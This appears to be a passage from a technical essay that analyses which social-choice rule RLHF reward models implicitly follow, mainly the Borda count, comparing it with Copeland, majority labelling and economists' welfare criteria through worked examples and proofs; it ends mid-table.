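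The fit puts B first, although a plain count of wins would put A far ahead. A 95% win rate implies A leads the weak rival by 3, a 12% win rate implies B trails the strong rival by 2, and the direct comparisons imply B leads A by 1. The true scores have all three of these differences, so the fit recovers them.

However, the order of A and B now depends entirely on the ten judgments that compare them directly. The comparisons link the four options in a chain, so the other 200 judgments provide no indirect evidence about which of the two is better. In a random sample of ten, A wins more than half about 3% of the time, which would reverse the ranking, and ties with B another 7% of the time.

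Correcting for opponents also relies on the model being right. In the presentation example, suppose the developer never compares A with B directly. A barely beats C and B always beats C, so the fitted model scores B much higher than A. A majority prefers A to B, but the data can't show this without direct comparisons.

Real datasets vary widely in how balanced they are. According to the InstructGPT paper, as quoted by Xiao and colleagues, annotators ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt. Each ranking gives exactly one judgment on every pair, or 6 to 36 in total, so the design is balanced within a prompt. At the other extreme, developers may generate a new pair of answers for each judgment, so that each answer is compared with only one other. Different pairs are then connected only through the features that the neural network learns, as discussed below.

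### Labels decided by majority vote

Sometimes several annotators judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this, treating the size of the majority as noise. Win rates above one half then become 1, and those below one half become 0. An option's total wins now equal the number of rivals it beats by majority, called its *Copeland score*. Xiao and colleagues show that when every pair has one label, the fitted reward model ranks options by this score.

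In the presentation example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A moves from second place under the Borda rule to first under the Copeland rule. The Copeland rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, and it reproduces the majority ranking whenever the majorities form no cycle. The Borda rule guarantees neither, as the same example shows.

The proof needs one repair because, after majority voting, a Condorcet winner wins every comparison, so the training loss has no minimum at finite scores. Adding the regularisation term described earlier fixes this and preserves the Copeland order.

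The drawback of majority labelling is that a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. If two of the 100 judgments in each of A's comparisons changed sides, A would lose to both B and C by 49 to 51 and fall from first place to last, while its Borda score would fall only from 0.51 to 0.49. Small panels also make the label nearly random here, since the majority of three annotators would favour A over B only 51.5% of the time. To get the right label 95% of the time, a developer would need about 6,800 judgments on that pair.

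Copeland does not solve the clone problem either. X, Y and Z from the earlier table each beat one rival. Adding a copy of Z gives Y a second win while X still has only one, so Y moves from a three-way tie to first place. A Condorcet winner is safer, since it stays first as long as it also beats the new option.

Xiao and colleagues use the Copeland result to explain why RLHF works well despite its link to Borda. They argue that developers rarely pay for more than one judgment per pair. If every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label, each observed win rate is 0 or 1, and ordinary fitting gives the Copeland order without a majority vote. They conclude that, under this assumption, reward learning picks the Condorcet winner if one exists and follows the majority ranking if it is consistent.

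But the "majority" in this result is one person. Suppose a developer collects one label for each pair in the presentation example, each from a different annotator. B always beats C, while A has a 51% chance of winning each of its two comparisons. This gives four possible datasets:

| A against B | A against C | Chance | Top of the fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | A wins | 26% | A |
| A wins | C wins | 25% | three-way tie |
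| B wins | A wins | 25% | B |
| B wins | C wins | 24% | B |

With one label per pair, the fit ranks A first only 26% of the time and B first 49% of the time, even though A is the Condorcet winner in the population. A averages 1.02 wins, B 1.49 and C 0.49, which match their Borda scores apart from the scale. One label per pair therefore gives a noisy sample of the Borda ranking. A reward model trained on many similar questions would probably average out the noise and end up close to Borda again.

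The result still holds for the recorded labels. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities largely incidental, a side effect of annotation costs, and recommend majority voting when developers can afford several labels. They also note an exception to unanimity. If the only three labels form a cycle, the fit gives all three options the same reward, even though no pair has conflicting labels.

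### Rewards that share parameters

So far, every option has had its own score. A real reward model shares parameters across options, which lets it score answers no annotator has seen but also restricts which rankings it can produce.

With free scores and equal numbers of comparisons, the fit respects unanimity. If everyone ranks one option above another, the first does at least as well against every rival and so has the higher Borda score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that unanimity can fail when the reward is *linear*, meaning a weighted sum of an option's features. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model.

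The construction starts with three options and two features, say humour and accuracy. Option U has values (2, 1), V has (1, 1) and W has (0, 0). One group of annotators likes both features equally and ranks U > V > W. The other group dislikes humour, ignores accuracy and ranks W > V > U.

Suppose two thirds of the annotators belong to the first group. If the three rewards could take any values, the best fit would space them evenly, at 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The options' humour scores are also evenly spaced, so the best linear reward is 0.47 times humour, with no weight on accuracy.

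Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of W with slightly less humour and a slightly larger gain in accuracy. The first group prefers the copy because the accuracy outweighs the lost humour, and the second group prefers it because it is less funny. But the fitted reward depends only on humour, so it ranks the copy below W. They also add near-copies of U and V, and prove that the fitted weights change very little if all the copies are close enough to the originals. The refitted reward therefore still ranks the copy of W below W, even though the data now include the comparison on which both groups agree.

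*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler account of why this happens. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large reward gap produces a high loss because it makes the minority's judgments very unlikely under the model. Disagreement therefore limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, the fit prioritises the comparisons that reduce the loss most, which are those that are common or involve large differences in features. W and its copy are so similar that ranking them the wrong way round adds almost nothing to the loss.

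Reversing two nearly identical answers also does little harm in itself. The same weights cause a more serious problem when they score new answers. An unseen answer with the values (−2, 3) has much less humour than W and is much more accurate. Both groups clearly prefer it to W, but its reward is −0.94, as far below W's reward as U's is above W's, so the language model would learn to avoid it during training.

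Unanimity can fail even with more flexible rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and, given suitable limits on the parameters, for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. In each case they fix the type of reward first and then build a dataset on which unanimity fails. For polynomials of degree $d$ the proof uses $d(d+1)+2$ options, so 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A network large enough to give every option in a dataset its own score could still respect unanimity on that dataset. For the large networks that developers use, these theorems therefore mainly raise a concern about how rewards generalise.

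Large groups of people are rarely unanimous, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An answer that is worse than another on every principle should not get a higher reward.

Majority voting helps less with linear rewards than it did with free scores. Ge and colleagues show that a loss based on majority labels makes a linear reward follow a consistent majority ranking whenever some set of weights can produce it. But they prove that any linear rule that depends only on which option the majority prefers in each pair must sometimes violate unanimity.

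The proposed alternative is *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, where Pareto optimality is another name for unanimity. For first place, the rule picks the option with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward could rank first without reversing a unanimous preference. It then fills second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continues down the list. A fairly small linear program can check each candidate for each place.

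This rule respects unanimity and follows a consistent majority ranking when a linear reward can produce it. It also puts an option first if most people rank it first, and the winner stays first if someone moves it up their ranking. In the humour example, the rule adopts the larger group's ranking, so the near-copy ends up above W, but the smaller group has no influence on any pair where the groups disagree.

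Ge and colleagues' proposal is theoretical, and they did not test it against ordinary RLHF. Applying the rule requires knowing the majority's choice on every pair and which preferences are unanimous, and sparse comparisons don't reliably reveal either. The rule also replaces the loss that existing training software minimises. Hollender and Kraiczy keep that loss and change the data instead. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the feature differences between compared answers all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Real answers won't satisfy this condition exactly, and the reward can still depart from a consistent majority ranking, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing or reweighting pairs.

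### Optimising with a penalty for drift

The last step is to train the language model on the reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, up to a constant, so the ratio of new to starting probability follows the Borda order whenever the theorem holds. The new probabilities may follow a different order because they also depend on the starting probabilities.

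In the presentation example, the fitted rewards are 0 for A, 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C. Suppose the base model writes A 90% of the time, B 8% and C 2%.

| Option | Base model | Trained with β = 1 | Trained with β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 84% | 40% |
| B | 8% | 15% | 60% |
| C | 2% | 1% | under 0.1% |

With $\beta = 1$, B's probability nearly doubles, A's falls slightly and C's falls by more than half. The changes follow the Borda order, but A remains by far the most likely answer. Writing $\pi_0$ for the base probabilities, B overtakes A only when

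$$\beta\,\big(r(B)-r(A)\big) > \log\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}$$

which here means a $\beta$ above about 3.4. This depends on the size of the reward gap, so knowing the Borda order is not enough to predict which answer the trained model will favour. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the model comes to write only the Borda winner, as long as the base model gave it some probability.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with unlimited data from the comparison pool, direct preference optimisation also produces the Borda order when responses are ranked by the ratio of their probability after training to their probability before it.

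The penalty creates a further problem if the answers in the comparison pool differ from those the base model tends to write. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the base model, so the reward mainly needs to identify the best of the answers that the base model is likely to write. But the Borda scores of those answers may depend mostly on how they compare with answers that the base model almost never writes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study this problem in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, using a fixed limit on drift from the base model instead of a penalty, and show that the two are equivalent.

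*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) summarises the result that Borda's worst-case loss of average utility, compared with the best model within the limit, grows exponentially with how reliably annotators pick the option they value more. The bad cases all involve a strong mismatch between the pool and the base model, and Borda will probably do better without one.

This kind of mismatch can arise whenever a developer reuses old comparisons or an existing reward model. In the presentation example, suppose an earlier, wordier model produced the pool, and the new base model writes A and B but never C, the padded reply. The trained model will never write C, but the reward model still ranks B above A because C was in the old data.

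## Criteria that count choices, the closest match to reward learning

A counting criterion scores each option by a weighted sum of how often people chose it. The Borda score is a sum of this kind, so a reward model that meets the conditions of the Borda theorem ranks options by a counting criterion. Chambers and Hayashi worked out which counting criteria satisfy a few consistency requirements. If every menu has two options and the criterion treats all options alike, only Borda satisfies them. Their result is about one person's inconsistent choices, so its link to reward models has to be derived.

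### From choice frequencies to a ranking

Chambers and Hayashi start with a table of choice frequencies. Each row is a *situation* $\theta$, meaning a menu plus any framing, and gives the share $p(x|\theta)$ of occasions on which the person chose $x$. The shares can contradict each other in any way. Chambers and Hayashi look for a rule, which they call an *individual welfare functional*, that turns every possible table into a complete ranking without cycles.

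They require only that the rule treat different datasets consistently, and don't try to define welfare, which they think depends on both the chooser and the economist. Their main axiom is *Combination*. Suppose someone chooses differently on cloudy and sunny days, and the rule ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$ for each kind of day. Then it must also rank $x$ at least as high as $y$ when the two sets of choice frequencies are mixed, and strictly higher if it ranked $x$ strictly higher for at least one kind of day.

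The weather here is a hidden context. An economist who doesn't know whether it was cloudy sees only the mixture of choices, just as a reward model is trained only on pooled judgments. Chambers and Hayashi acknowledge that replacing an unknown context with average frequencies may throw away important data.

In the presentation example, the contexts are a mood for brevity and a mood for comfort. B is better than C in both, so Combination requires B to rank above C overall. Whether A is better than B depends on the mood, so Combination does not constrain how those two rank against each other.

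Two more axioms are mostly technical. *Diversity* requires that for any order of any four options, some possible data would produce that order. The theory therefore needs at least four options, and it rules out a criterion that favours a particular option whatever the person does. *Continuity* prevents a strict ranking from flipping when the frequencies change by an arbitrarily small amount.

These three axioms already force the ranking to come from a weighted sum of choice frequencies. But the sum can still be strange. The welfare of $x$ might depend on how often the person chose $y$ over $z$. A fourth axiom, *Binary Independence/Monotonicity*, excludes this. The ranking of $x$ and $y$ may depend only on how often the person chose each of them, and choosing $x$ more often must count in its favour. For menus of at least four options, adding the rule that two options nobody ever chooses are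 tied gives

$$W(x) = \sum_{\theta \text{ containing } x} u_x(\theta)\,p(x|\theta)$$

where the weights $u_x(\theta)$ are all positive. Each weight expresses what Chambers and Hayashi call a prior view about how important it is that someone chose $x$ in that situation. The axioms don't determine the weights, so the economist has to supply them.

The weights determine which present is better when the friend picks $x$ from $\{x,y\}$ and $y$ from $\{x,y,z\}$. If a choice from three options has more weight than a choice from two, $y$ is better, and if direct comparisons have more weight, $x$ is. Weights can also correct for framing. Chambers and Hayashi suggest giving more credit to an option chosen from the end of a list, since people are less likely to pick it there. A developer could do the same for the second of two answers shown to an annotator, but the standard reward-model loss gives every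 judgment the same weight.

If the choices are perfectly consistent and the weights depend only on menu size, the criterion returns the person's own ranking whatever the weights are.

### Menus of two

Pairwise data need extra axioms, because Binary Independence does little when all menus are pairs. Chambers and Hayashi call it vacuous in this case, which is slightly too strong. With four options, it still stops the ranking of $x$ and $y$ from depending on how $z$ fares against $w$. But it allows a win for $x$ over $z$ to raise $x$ by one amount and lower $z$ by another.

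One can see what is left by writing out the weighted sum for pairs. The first three axioms make the welfare of $x$ a weighted sum of all the win rates, possibly plus a constant. Independence requires any two options outside a pair to respond equally to that pair's win rate, so one can subtract this common response from every option without changing the ranking. What remains is

$$W(x) = k_x + \sum_{b \neq x} w(x,b)\,P(x,b)$$

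Monotonicity makes every weight $w(x,b)$ positive. But $w(x,b)$ need not equal $w(b,x)$, and the constant $k_x$ could give some options a head start.

Chambers and Hayashi's two additional axioms rule out these possibilities. *Proportionality*, in the form their proof uses, requires that when judgments move from $y$ to $x$ within the pair $\{x,y\}$, $x$ shifts twice as much relative to $y$ as it does relative to a third option $z$, because $x$ rises and $y$ falls by the same amount. So $w(x,y) = w(y,x)$. *Strong Dummy* requires two options to tie if they split their own comparison evenly and lose to everything else, which makes all the constants equal.

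Finally, *Neutrality* requires that relabelling the options only relabels the ranking. Chambers and Hayashi prove that the weights can then depend only on the size of the menu. In pairwise data every menu has the same size, so there is a single weight $w$ and

$$W(x) = w \sum_{b \neq x} P(x,b)$$

Dividing by $w$ and by the number of other options gives the average win rate of $x$ against them. This is its Borda score when every option is equally common in the comparison pool. So if the pool is uniform and the conditions of the Borda theorem hold, the reward order is the only ranking of complete pairwise data that satisfies all of these axioms.

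The presentation example has too few options for the uniqueness proof, but the formula still applies. A beats one more rival than B does in the brevity mood and two fewer in the comfort mood, so on average it trails B by 0.47 wins. B ranks higher because the weights are equal, which makes a lead of two places count twice as much as a lead of one.

### Weights that nobody chose

The match is looser when some options are more common in the pool than others. The Borda score then weights the win rate of $x$ against $b$ by $D(b)$, the share of $b$ in the pool. Suppose C makes up half the pool, with A and B a quarter each. If another 10 in every 100 judgments between A and C went to A, A's score would rise by 0.05 and C's would fall by only 0.025. This violates Proportionality. It also violates Neutrality, because the score treats common options differently from rare ones. The score is still a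 weighted sum of win rates, so it belongs to the wider family that the first three axioms allow.

The weighting is harder to defend as a prior view about which comparisons matter more. An economist using this criterion would have to explain why beating C matters twice as much as beating B. In reward modelling, beating C usually counts for more because the language model wrote many answers like C.

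Chambers and Hayashi tried to prevent the results from depending on how often a person happened to face each situation. They imagine data in which someone faces $\{x,y\}$ ten times but $\{x,z\}$ and $\{y,z\}$ only once each. A plain count of choices would probably favour $x$ and $y$ because $z$ was rarely on offer. They therefore first convert the choices in each situation into shares, so the number of times the person faced it has no effect. If some options appear in more situations than others, the economist can also divide an option's weights by the number of situations that contain it.

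A reward model neither converts counts to shares nor weights every pair equally. Suppose there are 100 judgments on A against B, 100 on A against C, and only two on B against C, both for B. B's share against C is 100%, just as it was with 100 judgments, so a count that weights the pairs equally puts B first. The fitted reward model puts A first, because B needs a third win over C to overtake A.

In the fit, the number of judgments on a pair determines how much weight that comparison gets, as well as indicating how much is known about it. Two judgments are weak evidence that B always beats C, and it is fair to criticize the welfare framework for treating shares as known and not accounting for sampling error. But the small sample doesn't explain why the fit puts A first. If every count were multiplied by 20,000, B would have beaten C in all 40,000 of their comparisons, leaving no doubt about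 the win rate, and the fitted model would still put A first.

When options are compared with different alternatives, the fit also adjusts for how strong those alternatives are, which can produce a reward order that no criterion in the family gives. Suppose there are four options, and the only pairs compared are K with L, L with M, and M with N. Half the judgments on each pair are made on cloudy days and half on sunny days.

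| Pair | Cloudy | Sunny | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| K against L | 92% | 25% | 58.5% |
| L against M | 25% | 92% | 58.5% |
| M against N | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In a chain, the fit can reproduce every win rate exactly, so each reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, and the gap between K and N is the sum of the three gaps along the chain. On cloudy days this sum is $\log(0.92/0.08) + 2\log(0.25/0.75)$, which puts K ahead of N by 0.25. On sunny days the same three numbers appear in a different order, so K is again ahead by 0.25. But a fit to all the judgments together puts K behind N by 0.41.

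This violates Combination. Separate reward models trained on the two kinds of day would both score K above N, but a model trained on the pooled data would score N above K. The reversal happens because averaging 92% and 25% gives something near an even split, while averaging their log odds still gives a clear win. It can't happen when the comparisons are complete and balanced, because the order then depends only on average win rates. Preference datasets with a new pair of answers for every judgment are much closer to the chain than to the balanced case, though the rewards learned from them also depend on features shared between answers.

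A reward model trained on the majority's choice for each pair doesn't use a counting criterion of this kind either, for a simpler reason. Suppose three options form a cycle, each beating one rival by 64 to 36. They tie under the Copeland rule. If one option's win grows to 90 to 10, they still tie, although monotonicity requires that option to move ahead.

### One person with several motives

Green and Hojman (2015) also apply scores to inconsistent choice, but they use them to explain what the person does. In *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, a decision maker holds several preferences at once, each with its own strength, and picks from a menu by aggregating them as a voting rule would. Under a scoring rule, each preference gives an option 1 point if it ranks the option first in the menu, 0 if it ranks it last, and an intermediate score if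 it ranks it anywhere else. Each preference's points count in proportion to its strength.

Suppose the nervous presenter's motive for brevity has strength 0.51, their motive for comfort has strength 0.49, and second place out of three is worth half a point. Choosing between A and B, the presenter picks A, which scores 0.51 to B's 0.49. When C is added, they pick B, which scores 0.745 to A's 0.51. The scores with all three options are also the replies' Borda scores. The friend's choice of presents follows the same pattern.

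Green and Hojman prove that almost any rule of this general type can produce any pattern of choices, given suitable motives. Chambers and Hayashi report that Borda is the only exception among scoring rules. For example, a person who aggregates motives by the Borda rule never picks from a large menu an option they would reject in every pairwise choice. The options' average win rates against their rivals must themselves average one half. An option that loses to every rival has an average below one half, so some other option must be above one half and rank higher.

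The same is true of reward models when the data are balanced, which is an advantage. Counting first places can select an option that loses to every other option by majority. If 40% of judgments rank the options F, G, H, another 30% rank them G, H, F and the rest rank them H, G, F, then F has the most first places but loses 60 to 40 to both G and H.

In their earlier paper, *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, Green and Hojman infer a person's conflicting preferences from the choices and use those preferences, rather than the winning score, to evaluate welfare. Usually several sets of preferences could explain the same behaviour, so they calculate bounds on how much better or worse off a change leaves the person. Chambers and Hayashi point out that, without further assumptions about strength of preference, this approach yields a definite comparison only when all the motives agree.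 In the presenter's case, the only definite comparison is that B is better than C. A reward model fitted to the same judgments also gives A a definite place in the ranking, because it weighs one motive against the other.

### More data, and a test against stated preferences

A practical problem with cautious criteria is that they tend to rank fewer pairs as evidence accumulates. The unambiguous choice relation P* puts $x$ above $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. If someone prefers $x$ but picks $y$ by mistake 2% of the time, there is an 82% chance that they make no mistakes in 10 comparisons and P* ranks the pair correctly. Over 100 comparisons, the chance falls to 13%. Counting choices becomes more reliable with more comparisons, because it becomes almost certain that $x$ has won more often.

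Caliari (2023), in *Behavioural welfare analysis and revealed preference*, proposes a property called *Informational Responsiveness* to deal with this coarseness. Roughly, it requires a criterion to use all of the choice data. He shows that, as the dataset grows, the criteria with this property are the ones that recover the underlying utility ranking for a broad family of random choice models, which he calls preference monotonic.

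Under the Bradley–Terry model, counting choices can recover the true ranking, because Borda scores put the options in the same order as the model's true scores. This requires a single underlying ranking. The experiment with the hidden coin flip had two, one for each side of the coin, so more data would not have helped.

Caliari pairs Informational Responsiveness with a second principle, which restricts how a criterion may reorganise choices into revealed preferences. The resulting method, which Caliari calls the Counting Revealed Preference procedure, counts the preferences that each choice reveals. A choice from a menu of five puts one option above four others, so it can be reorganised into several revealed preferences. A pairwise judgment is already a single revealed preference, and counting these on balanced pairwise data would again give the Borda order.

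He then tested the idea on people. Participants answered a sequence of questions about outcomes that involved time and risk, then reported their preferences over some of the same alternatives. Criteria with Informational Responsiveness produced rankings that matched these reports significantly better than criteria without it, a group that would include P*.

For reward modelling this is encouraging but fairly indirect evidence. The test compares a ranking derived from a person's choices with one that person states separately, which few preference datasets allow. It supports using all of the data, but it doesn't favour equal weights, because many counting criteria respond to all the data. Still less does it support weights that depend on what a language model happened to write. The participants also ranked outcomes for themselves, whereas a reward model usually pools many people's judgments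 about text written for somebody else, so no single person's stated ranking could serve as the benchmark.

### What a counting criterion commits its user to

Anyone who adopts a counting criterion accepts that frequency measures importance. Chambers and Hayashi give the example of a person who chooses $x$ for five periods and then $y$ for five. This person probably tried both and learned to prefer $y$, but the criterion ranks the two equally because their frequencies are equal. They also mention addiction, where the criterion implies that someone who keeps choosing a harmful drug is better off with it, and Diversity prevents the economist from building the opposite ranking into the criterion. The first problem also arises, on a smaller scale, when an annotator gets better at spotting errors over several weeks, since the early judgments count as much as the later ones.

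Borda also lets third options influence the ranking of two others. *Interpreting the Will of the People* (Ambuehl and Bernheim, 2021) quotes Condorcet's 1788 complaint that Borda's rule uses votes comparing Peter or Paul with Jack to judge between Peter and Paul. The modern version of his complaint is that Borda violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy IIA, respect unanimity, avoid a dictator and work for every possible set of rankings.

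Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, argues that IIA is stricter than it needs to be. Its best justification is that it prevents spoilers, such as a candidate who takes first-place votes from a similar rival and lets a less popular candidate win. But it also prevents a voting rule from taking into account how strongly people feel. His weaker condition lets the group's ranking of $x$ and $y$ also depend on how many options each person ranks between them.

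The presentation example shows how IIA differs from Maskin's condition. If the 49 had ranked B first, A second and C last, A would have come first with 151 wins to B's 149. In the actual data, the 49 put C between B and A, and B leads with 149 wins to 102. Everyone ranks A against B the same way in both cases, so IIA would require their order to stay the same. Maskin's condition permits the order to change because C is between B and A in the 49's actual ranking, rather than below both.

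He permits it because of the expected strength of each preference. To an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes the three options, every way of assigning three utility values to them is equally likely. If C ranks between A and B, the gap between A and B is the gap between the highest and lowest values. If C ranks above or below both, the gap is smaller, because it runs between the middle value and either the highest or the lowest. When the three values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the expected gap is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. On that reasoning, the 49 care roughly twice as much as the 51, and B deserves to win.

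Maskin proves that a continuous rule satisfies his weakened independence condition and five others if and only if it is the Borda count. Four of the five require the rule to work for all possible rankings, treat people alike, treat options alike, and respond positively when an option rises in someone's ranking. The fifth is a mild condition related to Combination: if separate groups all arrive at the same strict ranking, the option at the top must also come top when the groups merge. Nearly every standard voting rule satisfies these five, so the weakened independence condition distinguishes Borda from the rest.

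How well this applies to reward models depends on the assumption that the observer can't tell the options apart. Maskin defends it by supposing that society adopts the rule before it knows what the options will be. That is reasonable for a developer who chooses one loss function for millions of future comparisons. But C is B with a paragraph of padding, and anyone who reads the three replies can see that B and C will be adjacent in almost every ranking. An observer who finds C between B and A therefore learns almost nothing about how much the 49 dislike A. The inference may be right on average and still be useless when a language model has filled the pool with near-copies.

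This also explains how Maskin can say that his condition rules out spoilers even though Borda fails the clone test. He uses "spoiler" to mean an option that changes the order of two others by moving from the bottom of some people's rankings to the top. C changes the order by moving into the middle, so it isn't a spoiler in his sense.

Maskin's rule also requires each person's complete ranking, and his condition counts the options that each person places between two others. A dataset with one comparison per annotator doesn't contain this information. We can still compute the Borda score from it, because the score needs only win rates, but we can't check whose preferences the third options are supposed to reveal.

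### How people choose for others

Ambuehl and Bernheim studied which rules people follow when they have to decide for a group. In their main experiment, a participant in the role of planner saw how five other participants ranked three options, then chose one option for all five. Most decisions were about how to divide five work tasks among the group. Others were about which Swiss political party should receive a contribution on the group's behalf. Any decision might be carried out for a real group, and the planner had nothing to gain from it.

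Each planner made this choice for many sets of rankings. Ambuehl and Bernheim compared each planner's choices with those that a long list of known rules would produce, and assigned the planner to the rule that fitted best. They also searched for clusters of planners that no rule on the list described. The only important one they found was almost identical to a rule already on the list.

A large majority of planners behaved as if they were adding up points for ranks. The two most common rules were Borda and one close to *antiplurality*, which picks the option that the fewest people rank last. Rules that favour the majority winner or count first places were rare. The pattern was similar in general population samples from the United States and Sweden, where planners directed a donation to charity.

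Most planners using these rules would favor B in the nervous presenter case, as the reward model does. If second place is worth a share $s$ of first place, A gets 0.51 points and B gets $0.49 + 0.51s$, so B wins whenever $s$ is more than about 0.04. The value of $s$ is 0.5 under Borda and 1 under antiplurality.

The experiment also bears on whether third options are irrelevant. When Ambuehl and Bernheim removed an option the planner had not chosen but still showed how everyone ranked it, the planner's choices stayed consistent. When they deleted it from the rankings as well, choices often changed. Planners apparently used the removed option's rank as a clue to how strongly people felt, much as Maskin recommends. It therefore seems less odd that C can determine how a reward model ranks A and B even when the language model never writes C. Many people would also take C into account if they had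 the same information. However, they would see C only once in each ranking, while it may appear in half of a reward model's comparisons.

More than 60% of the planners went further than Borda, giving second place more than half the value of first. Their choices would sometimes differ from a reward model's. Suppose three people rank F, G, H and two rank H, G, F. F wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it has the highest Borda score and a balanced reward model puts it first. A planner who values second place at more than 60% of first would choose G, which nobody ranks last. Reward models therefore favor compromise options more than majority rule does, but less than most of these planners did.

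A developer couldn't follow the planners by reweighting win rates. Suppose half the people in one group rank F, G, H and half rank H, G, F, while in another group half rank G, F, H and half rank H, F, G. Every win rate in both groups is 50%, but the planners would choose everyone's second choice, which is G in the first group and F in the second. Borda is the only rule based on points for ranks that gives both groups the same result, a three-way tie. To use any other such rule, the developer would need to keep each annotator's complete rankings, like those collected for InstructGPT, instead of splitting them into pairs.

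## Criteria that rank the options differently

Counting is one of several ways to turn conflicting choices into a ranking. Some economists rank two options only where a person's choices agree, and leave the other pairs unranked. Others look for the complete ranking that contradicts the fewest choices, or rely on what people choose from large menus. In the presentation example, all of these approaches are compatible with ranking B, the warm reply, above C, the same reply with padding, but they differ on where to place A, the blunt reply.

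Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, state an axiom that helps explain this. If a person chooses $x$ over $y$ in every context, $x$ must be better for them, and if they never do, $x$ can't be better. Nobody picks C over B, so B ranks above C. Judgments between A and B are split, so the axiom allows either order, and an economist needs a further principle to decide.

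### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare through choice, without assuming that the person has an underlying true preference. Their *unambiguous choice relation* $P^*$ ranks $x$ above $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, add that the person must sometimes choose $x$ when $y$ is available. Without this condition, two options that never appeared together would each rank above the other. Most pairs of answers in a preference dataset never appear together.

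Bernheim and Rangel call a feature of the situation an *ancillary condition* if it may affect the choice but the economist treats it as irrelevant to welfare, such as the order of the options. To apply $P^*$ to reward modelling, one can treat the annotator's identity or mood as an ancillary condition. $P^*$ then ranks one option above another only if all annotators agree in all moods. In the presentation example, it ranks B above C but does not rank A against either.

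Treating mood as irrelevant is a judgment. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature of the choice situation would change if someone else chose on the person's behalf. The colour of a car wouldn't change, but the time of the decision would. They classify hunger as relevant to welfare, and would describe each option by what the person gets when hungry and when not. Someone could argue the same about the presenter's mood. The options would then be plans such as "A in both moods" or "A when I want brevity and B when I want comfort". But each annotator judged two replies in one mood, so the data contain no choices between such plans.

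$P^*$ never forms a cycle if the data include a choice from every menu. Suppose it ranked $x$ above $y$, $y$ above $z$ and $z$ above $x$. From the menu $\{x,y,z\}$, the person couldn't choose $y$ because $x$ is available, $z$ because $y$ is available, or $x$ because $z$ is available. But the data include a choice from this menu, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument works for longer cycles.

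This proof fails if nobody observed the choice from $\{x,y,z\}$. In an example from Bernheim and Rangel, a person picks $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$. From these pairs alone, $P^*$ ranks the options in a cycle, so each ranks below another. If the person also picks $a$ from all three, they have chosen $a$ when $c$ was available, so $P^*$ no longer ranks $c$ above $a$. It still ranks $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, so $a$ is the only option with nothing ranked above it.

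When choices between pairs of options form a cycle, a choice from all those options together would break it, but pairwise data never include that choice. Bernheim and Rangel consider using only choices between two options, since people may process these more accurately, but they point out that cycles are then no longer ruled out. Most preference datasets contain only pairwise choices.

Sparse data cause a different problem, because a few judgments can agree by chance. With one label per pair, $P^*$ ranks every pair. In the presentation example, B always beats C, so $P^*$ is circular in the 25% of such datasets where A beats B and C beats A. The chance that all labels for A and B agree is still 25% with three labels per pair, but falls to about 0.2% with ten.

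Bernheim and Rangel's main argument for $P^*$ is that it ranks as many pairs as possible without overruling a choice. A criterion overrules a choice if the person picks $y$ from a menu and the criterion ranks something else on that menu above $y$. If a criterion ranks $x$ above $y$ where $P^*$ does not, the person must have chosen $y$ at least once when $x$ was available, and the criterion overrules that choice. Any complete ranking therefore overrules some judgments in the presentation example. The reward order, which puts B above A, overrules 51 judgments in 100, and the opposite order would overrule the other 49.

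### Unanimous preferences and the reward order

If every judgment comes from a transitive ranking and the conditions of the Borda theorem hold, the reward order may take a side when people disagree, but it never reverses a preference that nobody disputes. One of those conditions is free scores, which the earlier example with humour and accuracy lacked.

To prove this, suppose everyone ranks $x$ above $y$. As noted earlier, $x$ then does at least as well as $y$ against any third option $b$, since anyone who picks $y$ over $b$ would also pick $x$ over $b$. When the opponent is $y$, $x$ wins every time and $y$ ties with itself, so $x$ does better by one half. When the opponent is $x$, $x$ ties with itself and $y$ always loses, so $x$ again does better by one half. Averaging over the comparison pool $D$ gives

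$$\text{Borda}(x)-\text{Borda}(y) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D(x)+D(y)\big)$$

The right side is positive, so $x$ gets the higher reward. This holds for any pool, so a developer can't lift C above B by adding more padded replies, though that can lift B above A.

Transitivity is essential to the proof. Without it, someone could pick $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $b$, but still pick $b$ over $x$.

### An annotator who chooses in circles

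Suppose an annotator picks the shorter of two answers unless the longer one has at least two fewer errors. The rule seems sensible, and the annotator always makes the same choice between the same two answers, but with four answers the judgments can form a cycle.

| Answer | Errors | Length | Beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
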